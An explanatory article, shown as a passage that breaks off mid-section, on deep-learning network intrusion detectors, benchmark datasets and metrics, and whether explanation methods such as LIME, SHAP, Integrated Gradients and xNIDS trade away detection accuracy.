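# Deep-learning intrusion detection with explainable AI: does transparency cost accuracy?

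## What a network intrusion detector does and what it means to explain one

A network intrusion detection system is software that monitors the traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when it looks like an attack. Security analysts then decide whether to block the connection, investigate further or dismiss the alert. James Anderson set out the idea around 1980, and Dorothy Denning proposed the first working system a few years later. Over the past decade, many researchers have built detectors using neural networks with several layers, which learn from large sets of examples to separate attacks from harmless traffic. These deep detectors score very high on public test data, but they give the analyst only a label and perhaps a probability, without a reason. *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* (Neupane, Ables and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a barrier to the analysts'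 work. Explainable AI develops methods for recovering the reasons, but much of the discussion assumes that a more transparent detector must be less accurate.

### Signatures and learned detection

Older detectors compare passing traffic with a list of signatures, which are patterns that people write to identify attacks they have studied. Two such tools, Snort and Suricata, are still widely used (Campos, 2026, *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*). An analyst can more or less understand a signature alert by reading the rule that fired. But nobody can write a signature for an attack nobody has seen, and the list needs frequent updates.

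The main alternative is anomaly detection, which treats unusual activity as suspect. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), writes that this approach could catch novel attacks, but that an attacker may gradually train the system to accept his activity as normal.

Both approaches can use machine learning. An anomaly detector learns from harmless traffic and flags departures from it. A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of harmless traffic and attacks. It shares part of the signature tool's limitation because it trains only on attacks that somebody has already labelled. Most of the near-perfect scores in the literature come from supervised classifiers.

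Encryption has pushed the field in the same direction, because many signatures look for particular bytes in a packet's content and encryption hides that content. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) describes a resulting move from inspecting content to inspecting summaries of which machines communicated, for how long, and how much data they exchanged.

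### From packets to a row of features

Networks carry data in packets, and a single packet gives little evidence of the intent behind it, so most learned detectors work on flows. A flow is the set of packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection, summarised as one record. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) gives the usual key for grouping packets: source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. A program called a flow meter reads these five values from each packet, then updates the open record with the same values or starts a new one if none exists.

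The meter closes a flow's record when the packet that ends a TCP connection arrives, when no packet has arrived for some time (typically 15 to 30 seconds on busy networks), or when the flow has been open for a fixed maximum, usually 5 to 30 minutes. These time limits can make ordinary traffic look unusual to a detector. If a session pauses for longer than the idle limit, the meter splits it into two records, the first missing the ending and the second missing the opening handshake.

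The meter uses the packets in the record to compute features, which are measured properties of the flow. Pekár and colleagues group these features into packet sizes, timing, volume and protocol information such as TCP flags (the markers that open, acknowledge and close a connection). Packet sizes are fairly stable, while timing also depends on congestion and the meter's location in the network.

CICFlowMeter, which was used to produce several of the standard datasets, computes more than 80 features per flow and writes them as one row of a table. The features include the duration, the number of packets, the largest and smallest packet, the mean gap between packets, and the number of packets with the SYN flag, which is used to open a TCP connection. Many features appear once for each direction, and the direction of the first packet counts as forward.

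Such a row can capture an attack like Slowloris, a tool that opens connections to a web server and keeps them alive by sending incomplete requests at regular intervals, until the server has no connections left for anyone else. The content of the packets hardly helps detect it, but a Slowloris flow should show a long duration, few bytes and long, even gaps in the table. Password guessing is harder to detect this way, because one failed login looks much like another and the evidence is the number of them. This is the main criticism El Mahdaouy and colleagues make of detectors that judge each flow separately.

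### The neural networks inside deep detectors

A feed-forward network is the simplest design. The row of features enters the first layer, where each unit computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The next layer does the same with the results, and the last layer gives a score for each class. Even a small network is hard to interpret. One with 80 features, two hidden layers of 64 units and two output classes has 9,474 adjustable numbers, and each can affect every alert.

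A convolutional network slides small filters along its input and responds to local patterns wherever they occur. This suits a sequence of packet sizes. Many detectors instead run the filters across the columns of the feature table, where columns are adjacent only because the flow meter wrote them in that order.

Recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), process flows in order and retain information from earlier ones. They can in principle detect a slow attack that no single flow reveals. Some variants also process the sequence backwards, but they can't be used for live detection because they need future traffic. Transformers, the design behind current language models, serve the same purpose by comparing all the flows in a window with one another.

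An autoencoder needs no labelled attacks. It compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. After training on harmless traffic, it reconstructs harmless flows well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alert. An explanation has to account for the size of that error rather than the choice of an attack type.

The usual alternatives to these networks are tree ensembles, such as random forests and the boosting program XGBoost, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Pekár and colleagues consider them the best balance for most practical work with flow data. They are not deep, but a few hundred combined trees are also hard to read, so dividing detectors into deep and readable ones leaves out a large part of the field.

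### The benchmark datasets

Nearly all published scores come from a handful of public datasets.

| Dataset | Year | Kind of network | Origin of the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 2009 | Simulated network from a US defence research evaluation of 1998 | Nine weeks of synthetic activity; a cleaned version of the older KDD'99 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | University testbed | Commercial traffic generator, with nine families of attack |
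| CIC-IDS2017 | 2017 | Small laboratory network, mostly office-type machines | Simulated behaviour of 25 users over five days, with staged attacks on four of them |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 2018 | Model company in Amazon's cloud, with 420 machines and 30 servers | Simulated users, with seven attack scenarios from 50 attacking machines |
| CICIoT2023 | 2023 | 105 internet-of-things devices | 33 attacks, launched from malicious devices against other devices |

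FKIE-CAD, the cyber-defence department of the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, traces NSL-KDD, the oldest entry, back through the KDD'99 competition data to the 1998 evaluation and advises using NSL-KDD with reservations, if at all. Tavallaee, Lu and colleagues (2009) made NSL-KDD by cleaning KDD'99 after finding a huge number of redundant records in it. *Contrastive-KAN* (2025), a paper on detection with few labels, describes the synthetic testbed behind UNSW-NB15, which ran on the IXIA PerfectStorm traffic generator.

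The other three come from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, which documents them in *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* and *CIC IoT dataset 2023*. For the 2018 dataset, the institute labelled a flow as an attack if its addresses, ports, protocol and time matched an entry in the institute's own attack schedule. None of the attacks in the five datasets came from real intruders, and several of the datasets have errors in their labels or construction.

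### Measures, and why accuracy misleads

Every measure is calculated from four counts. True positives (TP) are attacks that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are attacks that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless flows that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless flows that it does not flag.

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all flows
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the detector flags
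- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are real attacks
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless flows that the detector flags
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if either precision or recall is low.

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows in a day, 100 of which belong to attacks, and its detector has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 99 attacks, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless flows. Its precision is just under 1%, because only 99 of its 10,098 alerts are attacks. Its accuracy is 99%, because it classifies 990,000 flows correctly. A detector that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 99.99%.

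Axelsson made this argument in 2000, with a calculation that follows from Bayes' theorem. If a share *p* of all events are attacks, then

precision = *p* × recall / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate).

When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on the false-positive rate and hardly at all on recall. Axelsson imagined a small installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions that touch ten records each. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. He found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer tolerates, so he relied on studies of industrial plant operators, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm long before half of its signals are false.

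The problem is hard to see in benchmarks because attacks make up a much larger share of their traffic than of real traffic. CIC-IDS2017 contains 557,646 attack flows out of roughly 2.83 million, about one in five, according to *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025), a study of harmless traffic in these datasets. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the detector from the example above would have 96% precision on this dataset.

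When there are several classes, interpreting a score such as 99% requires knowing how it was averaged as well as which metric it is. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each class and gives every class equal weight, while weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size. In the million-flow example, F1 is 0.995 for the harmless class and 0.019 for the attack class, so the weighted average is 0.995 and the macro average is 0.51. Campos found a similar gap on UNSW-NB15, where a random forest that had to name the type of attack had a weighted recall of 80.5% and an equal-weight average of 38.2%.

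### What counts as an explanation

An explanation can cover one alert or the whole model. A local explanation of a Slowloris alert might list the long duration and the even gaps between packets as the features that raised the score most. A list like this, with a number for each feature, is called an attribution. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all traffic, for example that it relies mainly on the destination port. An analyst investigating an alert wants a local explanation. A global one is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to deploy the detector, because heavy reliance on the port number may look harmless in any one alert and become alarming only when it appears across ten thousand.

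The other distinction is where the explanation comes from. A separate procedure produces a post-hoc explanation after the decision, leaving the model unchanged. Many such procedures alter the input and observe how the output changes, and some fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single case. A readable model needs no second procedure because a person can inspect its decision steps directly. In a small decision tree, the path one flow takes from the root to a leaf is the local explanation, and the whole tree is the global one. A tree with thousands of leaves is readable in theory but too large to read in practice.

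Unlike a readable model's explanation, a post-hoc explanation can misrepresent the model, because the procedure that computes it only approximates what the detector does. Researchers use "faithfulness" for how closely the explanation matches the detector, and "stability" for whether the explanation stays the same across repeated runs or nearly identical inputs. The terms "interpretable" and "explainable" are less helpful because, as Pekár and colleagues observe, researchers do not always agree on the definitions. Neupane and colleagues reserve "interpretable" for models that people can follow unaided.

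### Three questions under one name

People who argue about "the trade-off" between transparency and accuracy often have different comparisons in mind.

One comparison is between a detector and the same detector with an explanation added. A post-hoc explanation does not change the network's weights, so the detector raises the same alerts with the same accuracy. When a paper reports post-hoc explanations "without loss of accuracy", that result was guaranteed. The drawbacks of post-hoc explanations are the extra computing time and the risk that they are wrong.

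Of these comparisons, only replacing the deep network with a readable model could reduce accuracy in the sense most people mean, because the two models can differ in what they catch. The size of the loss depends on which readable model is used. When Campos repeated a common experiment on CIC-IDS2017, a decision tree matched a random forest at an F1 of 0.997, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and is at least as easy to read, reached 0.814.

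Engineers can also use a model's explanations to change it without switching to another type of model. Suppose an attribution shows that a detector relies on a packet's time-to-live value, a counter that limits how far the packet can travel. In the 1998 data behind NSL-KDD, that value alone was often enough to identify attack traffic, according to FKIE-CAD's *KDD Cup 1999*, because of how the simulation worked. An engineer can drop the feature and retrain. The detector may then score lower on the same dataset but get better at finding attacks elsewhere.

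Researchers hold four views on these comparisons. The first is that one should keep the most accurate deep network and explain its alerts afterwards. Neupane and colleagues take this view, judging post-hoc explanation more appropriate for intrusion detection. The second is that a model whose reasoning people can read directly detects attacks well enough, and that an approximate explanation of an opaque model is a poor substitute. The third is that explanations improve accuracy by exposing useless or misleading features, which can then be removed. The fourth is that benchmark scores are too unreliable to show a trade-off in either direction. On CIC-IDS2017, for example, the best F1 that Campos obtained for telling attacks from harmless traffic fell from 0.997 to 0.596 when the test used attack campaigns that the models had not met in training.

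## First view: keep the deep network and explain its alerts afterwards

Supporters of the first view argue that a deep detector can learn combinations of weak clues that no analyst has described in a signature. Kitsune, a detector made of autoencoders, computes 115 features for every arriving packet, 23 for each of five time windows. An attack may change each feature only slightly and still change the combination enough to raise the reconstruction error. If new attacks mostly show up this way, a model small enough for an analyst to read would miss some of them.

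Supporters of this view add that a security team can keep the deep network and use a separate program to explain its alerts. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a deep network needs a simpler model that approximates it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed their explainer to treat the classifier as a black box, partly so that it would also work on future classifiers. A team could then choose a detector solely for how well it detects intrusions and add an explainer afterwards.

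### Where the trade-off claim comes from

This view matters only if readable models detect less. Detector papers tend to state this as background knowledge, and some took it from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. DARPA's call for proposals of 10 August 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asserts an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It gives deep learning as an example of the most accurate and least explainable methods, and decision trees as an example of the reverse. It offers no data and cites no study to support this.

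The call also announced a meeting for applicants on the following day, and DARPA's industry-day slides present the sentence's claim as a chart, with prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal. Deep learning is at the upper left and decision trees are at the lower right, with random forests, support vector machines and a dozen other techniques scattered around them. The chart is labelled "notional", so it illustrates an idea and is not based on measurements.

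The chart kept that label as it spread, including in the slides of the programme's manager, David Gunning, where the vertical axis has become "learning performance". Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call the graph notional and soften the claim to "there seems to be" a tension. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later DARPA presentation, labels the chart as the state of the art "circa 2016". A second version of the chart shows the programme's goal of making techniques more explainable while keeping their performance high.

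Detector papers tend to omit the caveat. In *Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System Using Explainable AI Framework*, Mane and Rao (2021) refer to the "accuracy vs interpretability graph" as if it were a finding, and they list a set of Gunning's slides among their references. Their own results suggest that interpretability reduces accuracy less than the graph implies. Their network, with about 1.3 million parameters, reached an accuracy of 0.824 on the official NSL-KDD test file, while five short rules learned from the same data reached 0.795. Unlike the graph, this comparison is based on measurements, though it covers only one dataset and one kind of rule learner.

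Tan, Ong and Leow (2025), in *A comparative study of deep learning-based network intrusion detection system*, write that explainability is typically inversely proportional to performance, and cite two other papers on explainable AI. Ayan, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement*, call the trade-off a fundamental challenge, but their experiment included no readable model. The claim may be right, but the sources usually given for it don't support it.

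### LIME

Detector papers mostly use the attribution methods LIME and SHAP, which need only the detector's outputs. Two other attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, use the network's internals.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds on Ribeiro and colleagues' observation that a complicated decision boundary often looks roughly straight close up. A simple linear model can therefore imitate the detector around one alert, even if it would fail everywhere else. The procedure has four steps.

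1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, each marked 1 for present or 0 for absent. In a text the parts are words. In a flow record, a part could be one feature, and "absent" could mean that a typical value replaces the flow's own value.
2. Switch random parts off, many times over, and have the detector score each altered copy.
3. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original: πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
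4. Fit a linear model to the detector's scores, with the close copies counting most and only a few features allowed.

As a formula, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here *f* is the detector, z′ is the list of ones and zeros, and z is the altered input that z′ represents. L measures how poorly *g* approximates *f* near the alert, and Ω penalises complexity. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K features. They pick the K features with lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares.

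In one demonstration, a classifier trained to sort newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones was right 94% of the time. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism group. The accuracy score did not reveal this. An intrusion detector that relies on the quirks of one recorded network has much the same problem.

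This method has weaknesses because its sampling is random and someone has to choose σ. Also, if the detector's score is highly nonlinear even close to the alert, no linear model will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the linear model's fit on the sampled copies and showing the result to the user.

### SHAP

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, borrows a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group fairly among its members. In Lundberg and Lee's version the features are the members, and the winnings are the difference between the detector's score for this flow and its average score. The explanation has the form

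g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M,

where M is the number of features, each z′ᵢ is 1 if the feature is known and 0 if it isn't, φ₀ is the average score and φᵢ is the attribution of feature *i*. Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME, DeepLIFT and four other methods all produce explanations of this form.

To find the attributions, SHAP needs a score v(S) for every set S of known features. It defines v(S) as the average output of the detector when the features in S have the values of this flow and the others are unknown. The attribution of feature *i* is then

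φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

with the sum running over all sets S that leave out *i*. The second bracket is how much the score rises when somebody adds feature *i* to the set. The first bracket weights that rise, so that the total is an average over every order in which the features could arrive.

This is easy to do by hand with two features. Suppose a detector flags a flow because of its SYN rate (SYN packets per second) and its duration.

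| Known features | Detector's average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| SYN rate only | 0.45 |
| Duration only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.85 |

If the SYN rate is added first, it raises the score by 0.40, from 0.05 to 0.45, and duration then adds another 0.40. If duration is added first, it raises the score by 0.10, and the SYN rate then adds 0.70. Each feature's attribution is the average of its two contributions, which is 0.55 for the SYN rate and 0.25 for duration. The attributions sum to 0.80, the total rise from 0.05 to 0.85.

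The SHAP values in this example also don't show the analyst that the two features interact. Alone, the SYN rate adds 0.40 to the score and the duration adds 0.10. When both are present, the score rises by another 0.30, which SHAP splits evenly between them. A detector with no interaction that always added 0.55 for this SYN rate and 0.25 for this duration would receive the same attributions. An analyst who concluded that the SYN rate alone would have scored 0.60 would be wrong, because its score in the table is 0.45.

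Lundberg and Lee justify dividing the score in this way with a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations of this additive form, only the Shapley formula satisfies three properties: the attributions add up to the detector's actual output (local accuracy), a missing feature gets zero (missingness), and a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more (consistency). LIME with its usual settings doesn't satisfy all three, because its weights and penalty are rules of thumb.

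Exact calculation is out of reach for most detectors. The 41 features of NSL-KDD form about 2.2 trillion sets. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, samples some of the sets and fits a weighted linear regression much as LIME does, but with the weights

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ],

where |z′| is the number of known features and C(M, |z′|) counts the sets of that size. With ten features, a set with one known feature gets a weight of 0.1, and so does a set with one unknown feature. A set of five gets about 0.0014. The nearly empty and nearly full sets count most because they come closest to isolating the effect of a single feature.

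SHAP keeps the one trained detector and fills in the unknown features with values from other records. Mane and Rao instead describe it as training a separate model for every combination of features, which is true of an older method, Shapley regression values. The usual shortcut in SHAP treats the features as independent, but network features are not. It can produce a UDP flow with TCP's SYN flags set, and the detector's score for that impossible flow is then included in the average.

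### Integrated Gradients

A more direct way to explain a neural network's alert is to use gradients. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes a little, and training software already computes it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows why the gradient at the alert itself is a poor guide. For example, suppose a network with one input computes f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though it alone produced the output. The same can happen when a detector's score for an attack has levelled off, so that raising the SYN rate further no longer changes it.

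Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral input, the baseline x′, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path.

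Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a path, only the one that uses the straight path always treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, adds that each uniqueness proof of this kind fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the result depends on assumptions.

SHAP's theorem and this one can't settle which method is right, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients disagree on simple cases. Suppose a detector's score is the smaller of two scaled features, so it is high only when both are. If the features are 1 and 3 and both baselines are zero, the score is 1. Integrated Gradients attributes all of it to the first feature, because raising the second makes no difference anywhere on the path from the baseline. The Shapley calculation gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan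 and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective. The choice could matter a good deal to an analyst, since she would look at one feature based on the first explanation and at both based on the second.

The analyst also has to choose a baseline. A black picture works well for images, but flow records have no obvious equivalent. After the usual scaling, a row of zeros stands for the lowest value of each feature in the training data, which isn't necessarily harmless. For example, one of the attack rules that Mane and Rao's rule learner found begins with the condition that the source sent zero bytes.

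### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a neutral one, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call the reference. It gets its answer in a single backward pass through the network. For every unit it records the difference Δ between the unit's value on the alert and its value on the reference. It then divides the difference in the output among the inputs so that the contributions add up:

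C₁ + C₂ + … + C_n = Δt,

where t is the output and Cᵢ is the contribution of input *i*. The multiplier of an input is its contribution divided by its own difference, m = C / Δx. Multipliers combine from layer to layer as gradients do. To get from an input to the output, DeepLIFT multiplies along each route through the network and adds up the routes.

Each kind of layer has its own rule. In a weighted sum, an input's contribution is its weight times its difference from the reference. For a unit that applies a non-linear function to a single number, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δy / Δx. Take a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). With a reference of 0 and an input of 12, Δy is 2 and Δx is 12, so the multiplier is 1/6 and the contribution is 2. A cruder method that multiplies the gradient by the input would give a contribution of 12. If the next layer multiplies this unit's output by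 0.3, the combined multiplier is 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.05, and x contributes 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 to the final score.

Shrikumar and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule misleads when a function returns the smaller of two inputs, because it gives all the credit to the smaller one. They therefore added a rule called RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and comes closer to the Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT may give different explanations for two networks that compute exactly the same function but are wired differently inside. Lundberg and Lee combined DeepLIFT with Shapley values in Deep SHAP, which passes Shapley values backwards through the network as DeepLIFT does with its own scores.

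### xNIDS

The inventors of these explanation methods tested them mostly on images, text and genetic sequences. Network traffic adds two difficulties. A deep detector's decision about one packet often depends on the packets before it, and the fields within a packet depend on one another. For example, a TCP port number is meaningful only in a TCP packet, and no packet is both TCP and UDP. *xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents an explainer designed for both difficulties and uses its output to write blocking rules.

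xNIDS first works out how much history mattered. It runs the detector on the current packet with only the last *l* packets before it and compares the score with the original one. If the two differ by 0.01 or more, it doubles *l*. If they differ by less, it halves *l*, and it stops after ten updates at most. Next it tries removing the packets of one host at a time, and then of one protocol at a time, and drops whatever the score doesn't need. This step matters for some attacks more than others. In a stream of similar UDP packets the latest one may suffice, whereas someone scanning a network for weak machines probes it through several protocols and the latest packet shows only one of them. By Wei and colleagues' count, between 26% and 36% of the attack samples in their datasets did not contain enough information on their own for a proper explanation.

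Like LIME, xNIDS then creates altered copies and fits a linear model to the detector's scores, but it samples more heavily around recent packets. It also puts related features into groups, copying the detector's own grouping where it has one. The fit minimises

(1/2n) × Σ (detector's score − linear model's score)² + (1 − α)λ × Σ √p_q ‖β_q‖₂ + αλ‖β‖₁.

Here *n* is the number of copies, β holds the weights of all features, β_q the weights of group *q*, and p_q the size of that group. The middle term pushes the weights of whole groups to zero, and the last term does the same for single features. So an explanation can drop all the UDP features at once and still select one or two of the TCP fields.

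To write a rule, xNIDS counts the packets behind the alert by address, port and protocol. If the largest count belongs to a port or protocol, many machines are probably involved, and the rule covers several hosts. If it belongs to a single machine, the rule blocks that host when the important features include several protocols or ports, and otherwise blocks only the one flow. The operator can choose a passive strategy, which blocks only flows, an aggressive one, which blocks whole hosts, or an assertive one, which follows the scope that xNIDS worked out. A whitelist protects critical services. In one example, the explanation consists of TCP, the SYN flag and one source address, with twelve packets from that address. This calls for blocking a single flow, but the operator has chosen the aggressive strategy, so xNIDS writes a rule that drops everything from the address for 600 seconds. It can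 write the rule for the Linux firewall iptables and three other tools.

Wei and colleagues tested xNIDS on four deep detectors: Kitsune, the bot detector ODDS, and two trained on NSL-KDD. Removing the features that xNIDS ranked highest lowered the detectors' scores faster than removing those chosen by LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients or two other methods. Repeated runs of xNIDS also agreed more often, with a stability score of at least 0.81, compared with at most 0.64 for the other sampling methods. Wei and colleagues tuned xNIDS by grid search but report fixed settings for LIME and the other methods, which may account for some of the gap.

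The explanations did not change Kitsune's alerts, which had a recall of 0.997, but the strategy for turning each explanation into a blocking rule affected how much malicious traffic got through. On average, the aggressive strategy stopped 97.3% of malicious traffic but cut off many harmless connections from infected machines. The assertive strategy stopped 95.7% of malicious traffic and let 98.5% of harmless traffic through. The passive strategy blocked only 0.3% of harmless traffic, but it stopped only 74.3% of malicious traffic because an infected machine can switch to another protocol.

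Wei and colleagues also used the explanations to deal with false alarms. One large group, 137,583 samples, was harmless traffic from infected machines. The detector still flagged all of them after the repair, but narrower rules no longer blocked them. In another group, harmless traffic of a kind the detector had not seen before, retraining with added data cut false alarms from 35,676 to 1,192. Both repairs are useful, but only the first leaves the network unchanged. Attackers can still evade the system. In a preliminary test with 600 disguised attack samples of three types, between 33% and 53% got past it.

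### Reported accuracy, and what "no loss" means

The papers that take this approach report high scores, and the way each of them tested has a lot to do with it.

| Work | Detector | Dataset and test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayan and colleagues | Convolutional network | NSL-KDD, five classes, 80/20 split of a single file | Accuracy 0.99, macro-F1 0.86 |
| Ayan and colleagues | LSTM | The same | Accuracy 0.99, macro-F1 0.93 |
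| Mane and Rao | Feed-forward network | NSL-KDD, attack or harmless, separate official test file | Accuracy 0.824, recall 0.713 |
| Tan and colleagues | TabNet, a network designed for tables | AWID3, 15% of the data held back | Accuracy 99.99% |
| Wei and colleagues | Kitsune | Kitsune's own dataset, original split | Recall 0.997, false-positive rate 0.001 |
| Wei and colleagues | ODDS | CIC-DoS2017, original split | Recall 0.947, false-positive rate 0.035 |

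The gap between 0.99 and 0.824 on NSL-KDD is too large for the choice of network to explain easily. Ayan and colleagues split a single file of 125,973 records into training and test parts, while Mane and Rao tested on a separate file. The tasks also differ, since one study names the type of attack and the other only separates attacks from harmless traffic, but naming the type is normally harder.

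The accuracy of 0.99 also hides poor detection of rare attacks. NSL-KDD has only 52 records of user-to-root attacks, in which someone with an ordinary account gains an administrator's powers. On this class, the convolutional network reached an F1 of 0.40 and found 33% of the attacks in the test set, while the LSTM reached an F1 of 0.33 and found 23%.

Ayan and colleagues' set-up is also a weak test of the argument that deep networks find patterns nobody wrote down. They gave the LSTM each record as a sequence of length one, so it never saw an earlier connection, and they ran the convolutional filters across 41 feature columns whose order means little. Neither network therefore learned the slow, spread-out behaviour that supporters of deep detectors usually have in mind.

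AWID3 is a collection of attacks on Wi-Fi networks. Tan and colleagues used seven of its thirteen kinds of attack and 15 features per frame. They report a split of 75% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, which adds up to 105%. Among 2,336,237 test samples, their deep network, TabNet, missed four intrusions and raised 213 false alarms. About 97% of the samples they drew on were harmless, so a detector that never raised an alert would have been about 97% accurate. TabNet's accuracy was 0.03 percentage points higher than the best earlier result they list for the same attacks, which was 99.96% from extra trees, a method related to the random forest.

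SHAP and LIME did not affect any of these scores. Like other post-hoc methods, they leave the detector unchanged, so "no loss of accuracy" is necessarily true. LIME only sends inputs to the classifier and uses its outputs, and "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced Integrated Gradients, states that the method needs no modification to the network.

Explaining alerts afterwards leaves the detector unchanged, so any flaws it learned remain. In Tan and colleagues' SHAP plots for the attacks that decrypt traffic, the radio channel is the second most important feature. The people who made AWID3 had run one of these attacks, KRACK, mainly on channels 2 and 13, and recorded normal traffic and the other intrusions on channel 36. TabNet learned to treat frames outside channel 36 as KRACK. In a LIME explanation of a correct alert for another attack, the largest contribution came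 from the time elapsed since the recording began. Tan and colleagues noticed the reliance on the channel and traced it to the way the dataset was made, but counted the match between model and dataset as a reason for administrators to trust the detector. On a network whose ordinary traffic uses channel 2, the detector could raise many false alarms, even with a faithful explanation for each one.

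## Second view: use a model whose reasoning can be read directly

Supporters of the second view would replace the deep detector and its attached explainer with a model that an analyst can follow from the flow's features to the alert, so that the explanation shows how the model actually made its decision. Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her examples come from criminal justice, medicine and power grids, and some designers of readable detectors cite her.

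### Why an approximate explanation may not be enough

Rudin argues that a separate explanation can never match a complex model perfectly, because if it did, it would compute the same thing and nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. For a detector that raises 1,000 alerts a day, that would mean about 100 alerts with a wrong explanation.

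Agreement on the output is also a weak test, because two models can reach the same answers from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica imitated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so COMPAS may not use race at all. Similarly, if every attack in a test network goes to port 80, a surrogate might give the port as the reason for an alert when the detector relied on packet timing.

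Even a correct explanation can leave out too much. Rudin shows an image classifier whose attention map is essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute", so the map shows which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. Similarly, an analyst can't tell from an attribution of 0.25 for a flow's duration whether a flow half as long would also have raised an alert.

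Rudin's argument depends on treating an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. SHAP values don't imitate the detector, and they can be correct while revealing little about how it computed the score. Rudin would call such output a summary of predictions. Her reasoning therefore establishes that post-hoc explanations are incomplete, but not how much they miss. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a way to measure this. They add up the feature effects that an explanation reports, use the total to predict the model's output on unseen data, and score the match. On real datasets with dependent features, SHAP matched the model's output most closely of the four methods they tested.

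### Whether readable models must be less accurate

Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. When data come as a table of meaningful features, she writes, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than much simpler models after careful preprocessing. She criticises DARPA's chart and asks whether it would be fair to judge readable models by comparing CART, a 1984 decision-tree program, with a 2018 deep network. In her work on New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models performed as well as the black boxes.

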